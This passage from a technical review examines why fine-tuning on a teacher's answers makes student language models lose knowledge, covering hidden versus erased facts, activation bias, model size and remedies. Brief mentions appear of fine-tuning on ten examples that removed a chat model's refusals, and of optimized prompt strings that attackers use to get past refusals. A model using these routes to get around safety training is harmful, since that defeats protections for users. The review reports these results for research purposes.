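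One of their results also suggests that the common explanation may be partly right. Before training, the model's accuracy on weakly known facts was about 15% to 17%. Training on highly known facts alone reduced it to 4% or 5%, a drop that new facts cannot explain, while training on the mixture with unknown facts left it at about 14%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on easy facts made the model worse at retrieving difficult ones. Narrow, uniform training may therefore make a model lose some weakly known facts, even when it keeps the well-known ones.

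### What each explanation predicts

A typical dataset from a stronger teacher is uniform in style, unfamiliar to the student and full of new facts, so a loss of knowledge after training on it fits all three explanations. The explanations predict different results for datasets with only some of these properties. The evidence is weakest on datasets of varied answers by other writers, because the closest test measured mathematics rather than factual recall.

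| | Uniform answers by the student, in a new style | Varied answers by other writers | Uniform answers with only known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared style causes the loss** | Loss | Little loss | Loss, if the style is new to the student |
| **Unfamiliar teacher causes the loss** | Little loss | Loss | Loss only if the style is foreign |
| **Unknown facts cause the loss** | Little loss | Loss only if the facts are new | Little loss |
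| **Closest result so far** | Pirate answers did little harm outside IFEval | Human answers did more harm to mathematics than GPT-4's in tests by Ren and colleagues | Well-known facts survived, but weakly known ones suffered, in tests by Kaplan and colleagues |

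## Whether the knowledge is erased or only harder to reach

When a fine-tuned model gets a question wrong that it used to get right, its weights may have lost the fact, or they may still hold it but the usual prompt no longer brings it out. The common explanation assumes the fact is lost. A developer can recover a fact the weights still hold with a better prompt or a little more training, but has to teach the model a lost one again.

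*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a model's performance as the sum of its underlying knowledge and its "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a given task. Spurious forgetting is a drop in performance caused only by a loss of alignment.

Researchers look for hidden knowledge by changing the prompt, briefly retraining the model, undoing part of what fine-tuning changed, or examining the model's internal activations. Any of these methods can mislead if it supplies the missing answer. For example, a model restored to its original weights will answer every question it could answer before, even if fine-tuning had erased that knowledge. Recovery is strong evidence of hidden knowledge only if the procedure could not have put the facts back.

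### Changing the prompt

*Knowing but Not Saying* gives a fairly clear example of knowledge becoming harder to reach rather than being erased. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on multiple-choice medical questions, its exact-match score on TriviaQA fell by 21 points. The researchers examined 300 questions that the original model had answered correctly and the tuned model had not. For 77.3% of them, the tuned model's answer was too wordy or in the wrong format. With four worked examples in the prompt, the tuned model answered 90% of the 300 correctly. The examples were about other questions, so they are very unlikely to have supplied the answers.

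Most of this loss was therefore a change in how the model answered. But some of the new answers named the wrong person or thing, and the 10% that the prompt didn't recover may include facts the model had lost. The same training lowered the exact-match score of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 30.6% to 1.0%. On a measure that counts partial matches, its score fell from 39.1% to 13.6%. The change in format probably explains much of that drop too, but the model could also have lost some knowledge.

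Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed in 2023 that a model infers from its prompt which task to perform, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the new task without removing old abilities. On this view, a student model fine-tuned only on long bulleted answers may treat a short factual question as a request for a long bulleted answer. The evidence for this idea came from synthetic data and small networks, according to Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, tested it on larger models trained on several language tasks in turn. One of these models, asked whether one sentence followed from another, replied "Health and Wellness", a label from a different task.

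Sun and colleagues used an automatic search to find meaningless strings of text that restored the right answer when added to the prompt, and recovered over 90% of the forgotten answers. This is weaker evidence that the model kept the knowledge than it looks. Although the strings contain no readable information, the researchers searched for a separate string for each question and optimized it to produce the correct answer or the opening of a correct explanation. Attackers use the same search method to make models write things they would normally refuse to write. A useful control would be to search for strings that produce a *wrong* answer. If those are just as easy to find, the 90% recovery rate is little evidence of what the model remembers.

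### Brief retraining

In a better-controlled test, Zheng and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about those people, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

They then took copies of the model from different points in training, trained each copy for one pass on half of the original questions and answers, and tested it on the other half. Because the halves did not overlap, a model that had lost the facts in the test half should have scored close to zero. Accuracy was close to 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and 96% for the copy from the end of training. Almost all of the apparent loss was therefore spurious, though about 4% of the tested facts may have been lost by the end of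 training.

This experiment gives little support to the idea that an unfamiliar style caused the damage, because the old and new questions shared a question-and-answer format. Zheng and colleagues found that the first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the earlier question-and-answer training had. They conclude that those steps undid the model's alignment to the old questions.

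Their test of a real chat model is harder to interpret. Llama-2-7B-Chat stopped refusing harmful requests after training on ten examples that gave it an obedient identity. Training it on ten refusals then raised its safety score from 0% back to about 99%. This second round may have restored the original refusal behavior, or it may have taught the model to refuse anew.

Retraining on unrelated data avoids this problem. The recovery of mathematical ability in student models trained on their own earlier chat answers is good evidence that the ability had survived, although it was an ability to reason rather than to recall facts.

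### Undoing part of the update

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* explains how fine-tuning can hide many facts at once. In its simplified model, the subject of each fact is a vector

k = √α × μ + √(1 − α) × e

where μ is shared by all facts, e belongs to one fact, and α sets how much the facts have in common. A training step of size η on new facts then moves the internal state of every old fact by approximately

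−η × α × δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error gradient of the new facts. As in the averaging argument, the shared part dominates, so the old facts all move in the same direction. If the new answers all come from one group of words, this movement favours that group, and old facts whose answers lie outside it start to come out wrong.

In a test on a transformer trained on invented biographies, recall of the affected facts fell to 12%. Yet for 86% of these facts, the right answer still ranked first among the possible answers in its own group. Subtracting the average change in the answer scores restored almost perfect recall.

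In a second transformer, which also had feed-forward layers, recall of the old facts fell to 53%, climbed back to 93% and then declined to 75%. The model was trained only on new facts throughout, so the data could not have retaught the old ones. The recovery is therefore some of the strongest evidence that knowledge can survive a collapse in accuracy. The later decline had a different cause. Training also changed each old fact differently, and these changes accumulated. The study treats this slower loss as real forgetting.

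The researchers then tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model that recalled 87% of the old facts before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it on new facts, computed the change in each weight matrix, and removed the strongest single direction of that change, which accounted for about 15% of the change's squared size.

| New facts | Training step | Old facts recalled after tuning | After removing one direction |
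|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% |

Removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. The edit uses the original weights as a reference, so it identifies the source of the damage but doesn't prove that the tuned weights still held the facts. Even so, the model could recall most of the old facts with most of the update still in place.

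If a shared style acts on old facts as these shared answers did, it would mostly hide them, and the varied content would do more of the lasting damage. This is nearly the reverse of the common explanation, but it is only an inference, because the study varied facts and not styles. The hidden knowledge also might not come back by itself. With invented people, whose names gave no clue to their employers or birthplaces, recall of the old facts partly recovered as training continued. With real products, the kind of product helped the model guess the manufacturer, so the shared shift stayed useful and recall never recovered. A shift towards a uniform style might persist too, because it helps to predict every training answer.

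Other studies that undo or correct fine-tuning give weaker evidence:

- Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found that models trained on 1,920 factual questions did up to 14% worse on closed-book questions than models trained on 240. Resetting the weights that had changed most to their original values raised scores by more than 10% in some cases. They could undo up to 90% of the update without harm, but such a large reset could bring back facts that the tuned weights had lost.
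- *RE-Adapt* (2024) scales the effect of instruction tuning in Llama-3 from none to full strength. It concludes from closed-book tests that instruction tuning probably degrades pretraining knowledge. Weakening the tuning also moves the weights back towards the original model, so it can't tell hidden facts from erased ones.
- Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, attached a small correcting network to tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The corrected models reached 93.4% of their base models' average score on general benchmarks. But the researchers developed the correction with labelled general examples, so it may have taught the models something new.

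### A constant bias in the activations

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for shared changes in a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They studied 33 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. Twenty had learned false facts, such as bad advice on baking cakes, from synthetic documents.

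The researchers ran each tuned model and its original version on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions j, they took the activation h in the middle layer and calculated

biasⱼ = average over all samples of (h of the tuned model − h of the original model)

Averaging removes most differences that depend on a particular text and leaves the bias that fine-tuning added everywhere. When the researchers translated this bias into tokens, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 were relevant to the fine-tuning data, depending on the kind of model. When they amplified the bias in a model tuned on baking documents and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced a method for baking a cake instead.

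Minder and colleagues suggest that this bias is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by making baking words more likely in every context. The training data has no documents on other subjects to penalize this, so training does little to teach the model when to switch the feature off.

To test this account, they replaced the part of the tuned model's activation that lay along the bias with the corresponding part from the original model:

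h(new) = P × h(original) + (I − P) × h(tuned)

P keeps only the component along the bias, and I − P keeps everything else. Replacing the component along the bias raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models, so the bias had been helping there. On general text, the loss fell in Qwen3 1.7B and in a Llama 3.2 model, whose size the paper gives as both 1 and 8 billion parameters. It rose slightly in Gemma 3 1B, but replacing unrelated directions had a similar effect, so that result is unclear.

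In two of the models, a constant offset caused some of the decline in how well they predicted ordinary text, and removing the offset reversed that part of the decline. The test did not measure whether the models could recall facts.

The bias also shrank when the researchers mixed 40,000 fine-tuning documents with samples from C4, a large collection of web text, at ratios from 1:0.1 to 1:2. Even the smallest amount, 4,000 samples, reduced the bias substantially. At 1:2, amplifying the remaining bias had almost no effect in any of the three models. At 1:0.1, the bias in Llama 3.2 1B fell to the level of the untuned model, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This decline in learning was much smaller in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B. Training on fewer documents had a similar trade-off.

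The documents in this study mainly shared a topic. The amplified bias also reproduced some of their format, so a shared style might be switched on in the same way, but the researchers did not vary style separately. Broad chat tuning, which covers many topics in an assistant's style, left little or no detectable trace, which counts against extending the account to style. The researchers' methods mostly look for meaningful words and so might miss a bias towards a tone or layout, but a strong and general effect of style should have been easier to see.

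### Keeping the format out of the weights

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, tested an extreme case of a shared format. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model, mT5 XXL, to judge whether one sentence follows from another and to answer only "True" or "False". After 300 steps, the model also answered "True" or "False" to 90% of TriviaQA questions.

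To find out when the model learned the format, they shuffled the labels at random. The model could still learn from the shuffled data to answer "True" or "False", but not which answer was correct. At the first step, the gradients from the real and shuffled data pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1. By step 400, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2. This is direct evidence that a shared format dominates the early gradient, at least when the whole answer is one of two words.

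Their remedy, ProMoT, trains in two stages:

1. The model's weights stay frozen while training adjusts a "soft prompt", a short series of vectors placed in front of the input. The soft prompt absorbs most of the format.
2. The soft prompt stays frozen and attached while training adjusts the model's weights. The model already produces the right format, so little of the gradient is left to push the weights towards it.

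Afterwards, a developer can remove the soft prompt for any task that needs a different format. With one example question in the prompt, TriviaQA accuracy was 17.6% before fine-tuning, 0.15% after ordinary fine-tuning and 17.6% with ProMoT. ProMoT also did slightly better on the new task, with 92.8% accuracy against 92.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. Training the soft prompt and the weights at the same time gave only 0.75% on TriviaQA, so the two stages had to be done in order.

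Recovery was less complete when the model learned English-to-French translation. With four example questions in the prompt, TriviaQA accuracy fell from 19.0% to 3.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 15.2% with ProMoT. Fine-tuning may have erased some knowledge, or the soft prompt may not have learned the whole format.

ProMoT prevents damage in a separate training run and does not repair a model that already has it. So the results show that learning the format caused most of the lost accuracy, but they do not show that the facts were still present in the model fine-tuned the ordinary way. If a model outputs "True" when asked to name a capital city, that output does not reveal whether the model still stores the name.

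### Why a user may see no difference

A user who asks one question and gets a wrong answer can't tell whether the model has lost the fact or only failed to retrieve it. If a fact is missing from the answer, the user may not notice. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily facts can go missing. It compares models' answers to questions with and without small restrictions, such as a ban on commas or on the word "the". In one example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answer shrank from 685 tokens to 297 when it couldn't use commas.

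For eight questions and three tuned models, GPT-4o listed the factual claims in the unrestricted answers and checked which also appeared in the restricted ones. On average, 49.8% of the claims did. Two unrestricted answers to the same question would also differ in some claims, so ordinary variation may account for some of the missing ones.

The models had not lost all of the material missing from their restricted answers, because no weights changed between the free and restricted answers. When a model answered freely and then rewrote its answer without commas or "the", the rewrite kept 96% of the original length in Llama, 91% in Mistral and 59% in Qwen. Answers written under the restriction from the start were only 49%, 52% and 13% as long as the free answers. The two-step test measured length, not the number of facts, but it suggests that the models could have written much fuller answers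 under the restriction.

The study also links this fragility to style. Telling Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to leave out its conversational opening cut its average answer from 448 words to 113. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning ties a model's helpfulness to a few familiar templates, and that blocking part of a template makes the model give a short answer instead. Restrictions had only small and inconsistent effects on the base models. But the base models' unrestricted answers scored only about 6 out of 10 for thoroughness, against 8 to 9 for the tuned models, which left less room for a decline.

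The researchers also trained simple probes to predict an answer's length from the model's activations before it began to write. The probes explained 51% to 94% of the variation in length in tuned models and none in base models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if a restriction makes a model's answers much shorter, a probe can predict their length just by detecting the restriction. The probes did not test whether the model still represented the missing facts.

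A judge model that saw Llama's restricted and unrestricted answers side by side rated the restricted ones 23.4% less comprehensive. When the same judge scored each answer separately, its quality scores for the restricted answers were only 3.5% lower, because the shorter answers were still accurate and well written. A user normally sees only one answer and has no fuller version to compare it with.

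## How model size changes the damage

Developers mostly use a larger teacher's answers to train small models, so the common explanation would matter most if small models lost more knowledge than large ones. Several mechanisms could make small models lose more, but most depend on how much new content a model has to learn or how long its pretraining lasted, and only loosely on style.

### Room for facts

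Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated how much factual knowledge a model can store. They trained models of many sizes on invented biographies and calculated the smallest number of bits that could account for what each model had learned. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter if they saw each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit if they saw it 100 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

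At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters can store 2 billion bits. In the biographies, a birth date has 67,200 possible values, so specifying one takes about 16 bits. The birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun take about 32 more bits. With a few bits for the name, each person takes roughly 50 bits, so the model could store about 40 million people. A real model probably stores far fewer useful facts. When seven eighths of the training text was useless, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20, even though the model saw each of them 100 times.

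Once a model's capacity is full, it can learn new facts only by overwriting old ones, and a small model reaches that point sooner. But few instruction datasets are large enough for this to matter much. If 5,000 answers contain ten new facts each, at 20 bits per fact, they add 1 million bits, or 0.05% of what the 1-billion-parameter model can hold. Overwriting that much would lower the score by far less than the 2.5 points lost in the Alpaca example. A style takes up almost no room, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that a tone takes about 5 bits.

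Capacity matters more when there is a lot of new data. *Forgetting in Language Models* describes a model with 6 million parameters that was trained on 100 billion tokens, or 17,000 per parameter. When it was later trained on Spanish, it could improve only by getting worse at English. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English when training penalized changes to its earlier predictions. But fine-tuning on a few thousand answers in one format gives a model far less to learn than a whole language does.

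### Overlap between features

In the memory model described earlier, a new fact disturbs an old one in proportion to the overlap between their internal representations. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions have a typical overlap of 1/√d, which is 0.022 for a network of width 2,048 and 0.016 for one of width 4,096. Kaplan and colleagues use a heuristic argument of this kind to predict that wider models forget less. This argument applies to the random disturbance caused by many unrelated facts. A shared style pushes in the same direction at every step, so extra width protects old facts from it only if the network also represents style and facts separately.

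Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied how common patterns displace rare ones during pretraining. In their simplified network, a model of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility, which is

u = π × λ

where π is how often a task occurs and λ is the feature's strength within that task. A main feature with strength 1, in a task that makes up 0.25% of the data, has a utility of 0.0025. A minor feature with strength 0.01, in a task that makes up half of the data, has a utility of 0.005, so a narrow network keeps the minor feature and drops the main one.

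Huang and colleagues also withheld a rare task for 1,280 steps at a time. Narrow networks learned a little of it each time it appeared and lost it as training on the common tasks resumed, while wide networks retained it. Language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters behaved similarly, and gradients interfered with each other less in the larger models.

This closely resembles the common explanation, if we treat a shared style as the common task and an old fact as the rare one. Huang and colleagues prove that the pull of the common tasks weakens as the network learns them. In their experiments, the pull persisted because a narrow network could not learn those tasks fully. But even a small language model can learn to end every answer with a summary, after which little of that pull remains.

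Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, also found that narrower image networks reused the same units more. They measured how earlier training made later data harder to learn, which is a different failure from forgetting.

### Distance from the teacher

A small student probably writes less like a large teacher than a bigger student does, so learning the same answers would change its output more. By the formula used earlier, a student that would write an answer like the teacher's once in 400 attempts has to change twice as much as one that would do so once in 20. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training steps that changed a network's output more also tended to push it further towards forgetting the old task.

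In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested how student models of different sizes learn from different teachers. They trained ten Qwen and Llama models on solutions to up to 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared long reasoning, which included checks and changes of approach, with short solutions. They also compared solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with solutions from a 3-billion-parameter one. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks for some of the Qwen students.

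| Student | Long reasoning | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The smallest student models did better with the simpler material, and the largest did much better with the harder material. Differences of a point or less mean little, because one benchmark has only 30 problems and another has only 40.

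The tokens that shifted most in training were words such as "wait", "But" and "Let", which Li, Yue and colleagues attribute to speaking style. But "wait" often introduces a check, and long solutions contain more steps than short ones, so the two datasets differ in content too. The study also compares tuned students only with one another, and only on mathematics, so its scores don't show whether any student lost knowledge during tuning.

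Variety helped the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student. Training on one part long reasoning to four parts short solutions raised its average score to 45.9, higher than training on either kind alone. A 3-billion-parameter Llama student also improved. The researchers did not compare these gains with those of larger students, so the result doesn't show that small models need variety more than large ones do.

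### Long pretraining relative to size

Small models are cheap to run, so developers often pretrain them on far more text than their size would otherwise justify. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that this extra pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. They took versions of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same instruction data, using the learning rate that worked best for it. More pretraining always improved the model before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on standard tests of reasoning and question answering.

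Springer and colleagues trace this to a growing sensitivity to any change in the weights. In a model of 30 million parameters, random noise of a fixed size did more damage the longer pretraining had lasted. They explain the effect with a simple linear network, which learns its features in order from strongest to weakest. When noise of variance γ² disturbs the weights, learning the nth feature changes the expected loss by at least

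(2dγ² − σₙ) × σₙ

where d is the width and σₙ the feature's strength. A strong feature is worth learning despite the noise. Once σₙ falls below 2dγ², each further feature makes the disturbed network worse.

Random noise has no style, so this mechanism would make a heavily pretrained small model fragile whatever the style of its fine-tuning answers. It could worsen the damage from varied answers as well as uniform ones.

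OLMo-7B showed no such decline with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, while the decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500. The larger model would have needed about 17.5 trillion tokens to reach the same ratio, so this comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of long pretraining.

### Larger models that forgot less

The best-known evidence that size protects against forgetting comes mainly from image models. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, taught pretrained networks to recognize five kinds of object and then five others. To compare the networks at equal accuracy on the second task, they varied the learning rate and the length of training and found the best accuracy each network could keep on the first. A network with 5.7 million parameters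 lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first task, and one with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%.

Size gave no clear benefit to networks without pretraining. In pretrained networks, the representations of different classes also overlapped less as size increased, which fits the overlap mechanism. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) likewise reports that width strongly affects forgetting. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) describes more mixed results, in which longer training can cancel the benefit of scale.

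The first task in these experiments was something the network had learned in fine-tuning. A closer parallel to a language model's stored knowledge is the pretraining task, which was to sort images into about 26,000 categories. Ramasesh and colleagues tested this too, after fine-tuning on everyday objects or on photographs of house numbers:

| Network | Parameters | Before | After objects | After house numbers |
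|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest transformer | 5.7M | 27.2% | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Largest transformer | 86.7M | 47.7% | 43.0% | 30.2% |
| Smallest ResNet | 14.0M | 37.9% | 12.3% | 0.01% |
| Largest ResNet | 62.6M | 44.6% | 20.8% | 0.3% |

The larger transformer lost less than the smaller one in both absolute and relative terms. For the ResNets, the comparison depends on the measure. After training on house numbers, the larger ResNet had lost 44 percentage points and the smaller one 38, but both had lost more than 99% of their original accuracy.

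Ramasesh and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on language models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters, which they trained on film reviews and then on Wikipedia. The best combined accuracy on the two datasets rose with model size. But larger models predict text better anyway, so this result doesn't show that they forget less.

### Larger models that forgot more

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, found instead that larger models forgot more, at least between 1 and 7 billion parameters. They trained four sizes of BLOOMZ, a multilingual instruction-tuned model, on five tasks in turn, from simplifying text to writing headlines. They measured forgetting as the percentage drop from the starting score, averaged over the five stages. On MMLU, this drop rose steadily with size, from 9.5% in the smallest model to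 18.4% in the largest.

The scores before the first task and after the last one suggest a different reading. Random guessing gives about 25% on MMLU, so the last column includes only the part of the starting score above 25%.

| Parameters | MMLU before → after | Points lost | Share of starting score lost | Share above chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 27.2% → 23.8% | 3.4 | 12% | All |
| 1.7B | 28.7% → 24.5% | 4.2 | 15% | All |
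| 3B | 30.0% → 24.3% | 5.8 | 19% | All |
| 7.1B | 33.1% → 25.6% | 7.5 | 23% | 92% |

All four models ended up close to the level of guessing. The largest lost the most because it started furthest above that level, as Luo and colleagues suggest. The two largest models reached similar scores on the new tasks, so unequal learning of those tasks is unlikely to explain why one lost more than the other. The test can't show which model is more resistant to forgetting when all of them fall to the level of guessing.

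Earlier training made a large difference at a fixed size. On the same measure, LLaMA-7B forgot 34.6% on MMLU, while a version already fine-tuned on the Alpaca data forgot 18.1%. One teacher model wrote all the Alpaca answers, so fine-tuning on single-teacher data seems to have protected the model in later training, perhaps because it had already learned to follow instructions.

### Recent scaling studies

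Researchers have since compared more models, and the results still depend on which factors the researchers hold equal. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) measured forgetting in the Pythia family as the rise in loss on old text. The loss rose by 3.1 nats in a model with 160 million parameters, a 22-fold rise in perplexity, but by 0.10 nats in one with 12 billion. The paper attributes this difference to how little the large models trained for their size. For example, 40 million tokens are 0.25 per parameter in the smaller model and 0.003 in the larger. The paper also found that the large models forget when they train on more data.

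*Forgetting in Language Models* compares models after training each one to the same loss on the new data. Among models that also started from the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less. But a larger model reaches a given pretraining loss with less text, so it has more unused capacity. Developers, however, usually choose between models from one family, where the larger model has often seen at least as much text and starts with a lower loss.

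Shenfeld and colleagues also considered forgetting at a given level of new skill, using science questions as the new task. Their larger models started with better general abilities, but models of every size lost a substantial part of their old abilities when trained to high accuracy on the new task. *CapTrack* (2026), which tested many capabilities after several kinds of further training, found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting. Small models did worse mainly at handling citations.

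*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that the smaller models lost up to 80% of their pretraining progress when they were fine-tuned on scientific papers, while larger models kept more. However, the progress the larger models lost had taken more computing time to produce, because their pretraining had used so much more of it.

The experiments by Kaplan and colleagues described earlier offer the most direct comparison for factual recall. Unknown facts in the training data lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on known facts by about 18 points, but lowered the accuracy of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models by only about 9 to 12. This is evidence that new facts do more harm in small models, but not that a uniform style does.

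### Size and style together

None of these studies varied model size and stylistic uniformity together. Even if small models forget more than large ones, that would not show that uniform style harms them more, because they might forget just as much when fine-tuned on varied data.

Suppose a 1-billion-parameter model loses 6 points of factual accuracy after training on uniform answers and 5 after training on varied ones, and a 7-billion-parameter model loses 3 and 2. The small model forgets more in both cases, but uniformity costs each model the same single point. The claim about small models requires that extra cost to grow as size falls:

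(loss with uniform data − loss with varied data) in the small model > the same difference in the large model

To test this, researchers could compare fine-tuning on one style with fine-tuning on several, using two or more sizes of model from the same family. The models should have similar amounts of pretraining per parameter, and researchers should compare them once they have learned the new answers equally well. They should report losses both in percentage points and as a share of what each model knew at the start, because the two measures could give different answers. If the small model knew 40% of the facts and the large one 80%, an extra loss of 2 percentage points in both models would be 5% of the small model's knowledge and 2.5% of the large one's.

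## Tests of remedies

If a uniform style makes a student model lose knowledge, then varying the style and changing nothing else should prevent the loss. A remedy can therefore test an explanation, but only if it changes just one thing. Most remedies change several things, and some of the most effective leave the style of the new training answers unchanged.

### Several teachers instead of one

An easy way to vary the style of a dataset is to have several models write the answers. Schaffelder and Gatt tried this with Dolly, a public set of about 15,000 questions with human-written answers. They created one version with new answers from a single Llama-3.1 model and another with answers from four models of similar size by different developers. They then used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on these versions and on the human answers.

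They then measured how predictable the tuned models' answers were to the untuned model. The 8-billion-parameter model's answers had an average perplexity of 1.30 before tuning and 1.26 after training on one teacher's answers, so its output had become slightly narrower. The average was 1.38 after training on four teachers' answers and 2.68 after training on human answers. Models trained on four teachers' answers also kept a wider vocabulary and predicted human text better than those trained on one teacher's, while the range of meanings in their answers changed less.

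Schaffelder and Gatt did not test factual recall, but their datasets would suit a test of whether uniform style or unfamiliar answers cause forgetting. The 8-billion-parameter student was the same model as its single small teacher. Before tuning, the student's median perplexity was 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on those of other small models and 7.04 on human answers. Moving from one teacher to four therefore made the answers both more varied and less familiar. The student of one teacher should forget more than the student of four if uniform style causes forgetting, and less if unfamiliar answers do.

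Schaffelder and Gatt did test one earlier ability, refusing harmful requests. They counted how many answers to adversarial prompts a judge model rated both harmful and well written. Among four versions of the 8-billion-parameter model, the one trained on a single small teacher gave 36.3% of these answers, where an equal share would be 25%. With the 70-billion-parameter student, training on several teachers became riskier as the teachers got larger. They suggest that large models may differ in their safety behavior, which gives a student conflicting signals. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of diversity from that of mixing teachers that differ in other ways.

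### Varied wording for the same facts

Rewording gives better control over content. Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained language models on invented biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions about some of the people and tested them on questions about the rest. With one biography per person, the models got 9.7% of the test questions right. With five biographies per person, which gave the same facts in different words and a different order, they got more than 96.6% right.

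A model trained on only one biography per person can learn to predict a birthplace from the exact words before it, without connecting it to the person's name. Varied wording probably makes this shortcut less useful. Including questions and answers in the pretraining data from the start also made the facts usable, and accuracy exceeded 85% even with one biography per person.

The experiment shows that wording can determine whether a model is able to use a fact, but it covers new facts learned in pretraining and not the effect of fine-tuning on facts the model already knows. O'Neill and colleagues found that learning a fact in many wordings did not help it survive later training.

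*On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (2024) reports that small models performed better when their synthetic pretraining data was more diverse. The researchers pretrained models of 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 50 and 150 billion tokens of mixed real and synthetic text. They scored the diversity of the synthetic text by having a language model sort samples into clusters, and the models' performance rose linearly with this score. They also fine-tuned the models to see how the diversity of the pretraining data affected performance after fine-tuning.

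The researchers in that study varied the source material, the prompts and the models that wrote the text, so a higher diversity score could mean more topics, more styles or more teacher models. A developer can't tell from the score alone which kind of diversity helps protect a small model's knowledge. Schaffelder and Gatt varied the teachers but kept the questions the same, and Allen-Zhu and Li varied only how they expressed the facts.

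In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of adding variety to training text made from the same source documents. In their method, a model reads a document and proposes ways to study it, such as putting events on a timeline, drawing an analogy or writing quiz questions. It then applies each strategy separately to produce training text. One version of the prompt is general, and another specifies the kind of test to expect.

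Llama-3.1-8B was trained for 20,000 steps on each kind of text, with about 4 billion words of synthetic text per method. The first test in the table has 3,449 obscure questions with answers in Wikipedia, and the second has questions about facts in companies' financial reports. The model had no access to the documents during either test.

| Training text | Wikipedia questions | Financial questions |
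|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| General study strategies | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| Strategies aimed at the test | 66.3% | 61.5% |

Paraphrasing comes closest to changing style alone, and it raised the Wikipedia score by about 10 points over repetition. The study strategies added another 38 to 41 points, but they also changed which facts appeared together and how the text used them, so new wording alone doesn't explain most of this gain. Adding more paraphrases eventually stopped helping, probably because there are only so many ways to reword a document.

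Lin and colleagues suggest that the study texts led to higher scores than the question-and-answer texts because they were more diverse. The study texts overlapped less with one another, as measured by self-BLEU. Better coverage of the test questions doesn't explain the higher scores, since in a check of 100 questions the study texts contained the answers slightly less often than the question-and-answer texts did.

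A single model could supply the variety by using many strategies to write the study texts. The 8-billion-parameter student scored 66.3% on Wikipedia questions with texts it had written itself, and 62.3% with texts that a 70-billion-parameter model had written, also using many strategies. A 70-billion-parameter student likewise did better with texts from a model of its own size, scoring 77.1%, compared with 71.5% with texts by the smaller model.

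All these scores measure the learning of new material. Lin and colleagues mixed 10% ordinary pretraining text into every run to keep the model from deteriorating, so even the runs on their most varied data had a separate protection against forgetting.

### Replaying pretraining text

That protection is replay, which mixes old or general text into the new training data. If a fraction p of the mixture is old text, the average gradient is

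(1 − p) × g(new) + p × g(old)

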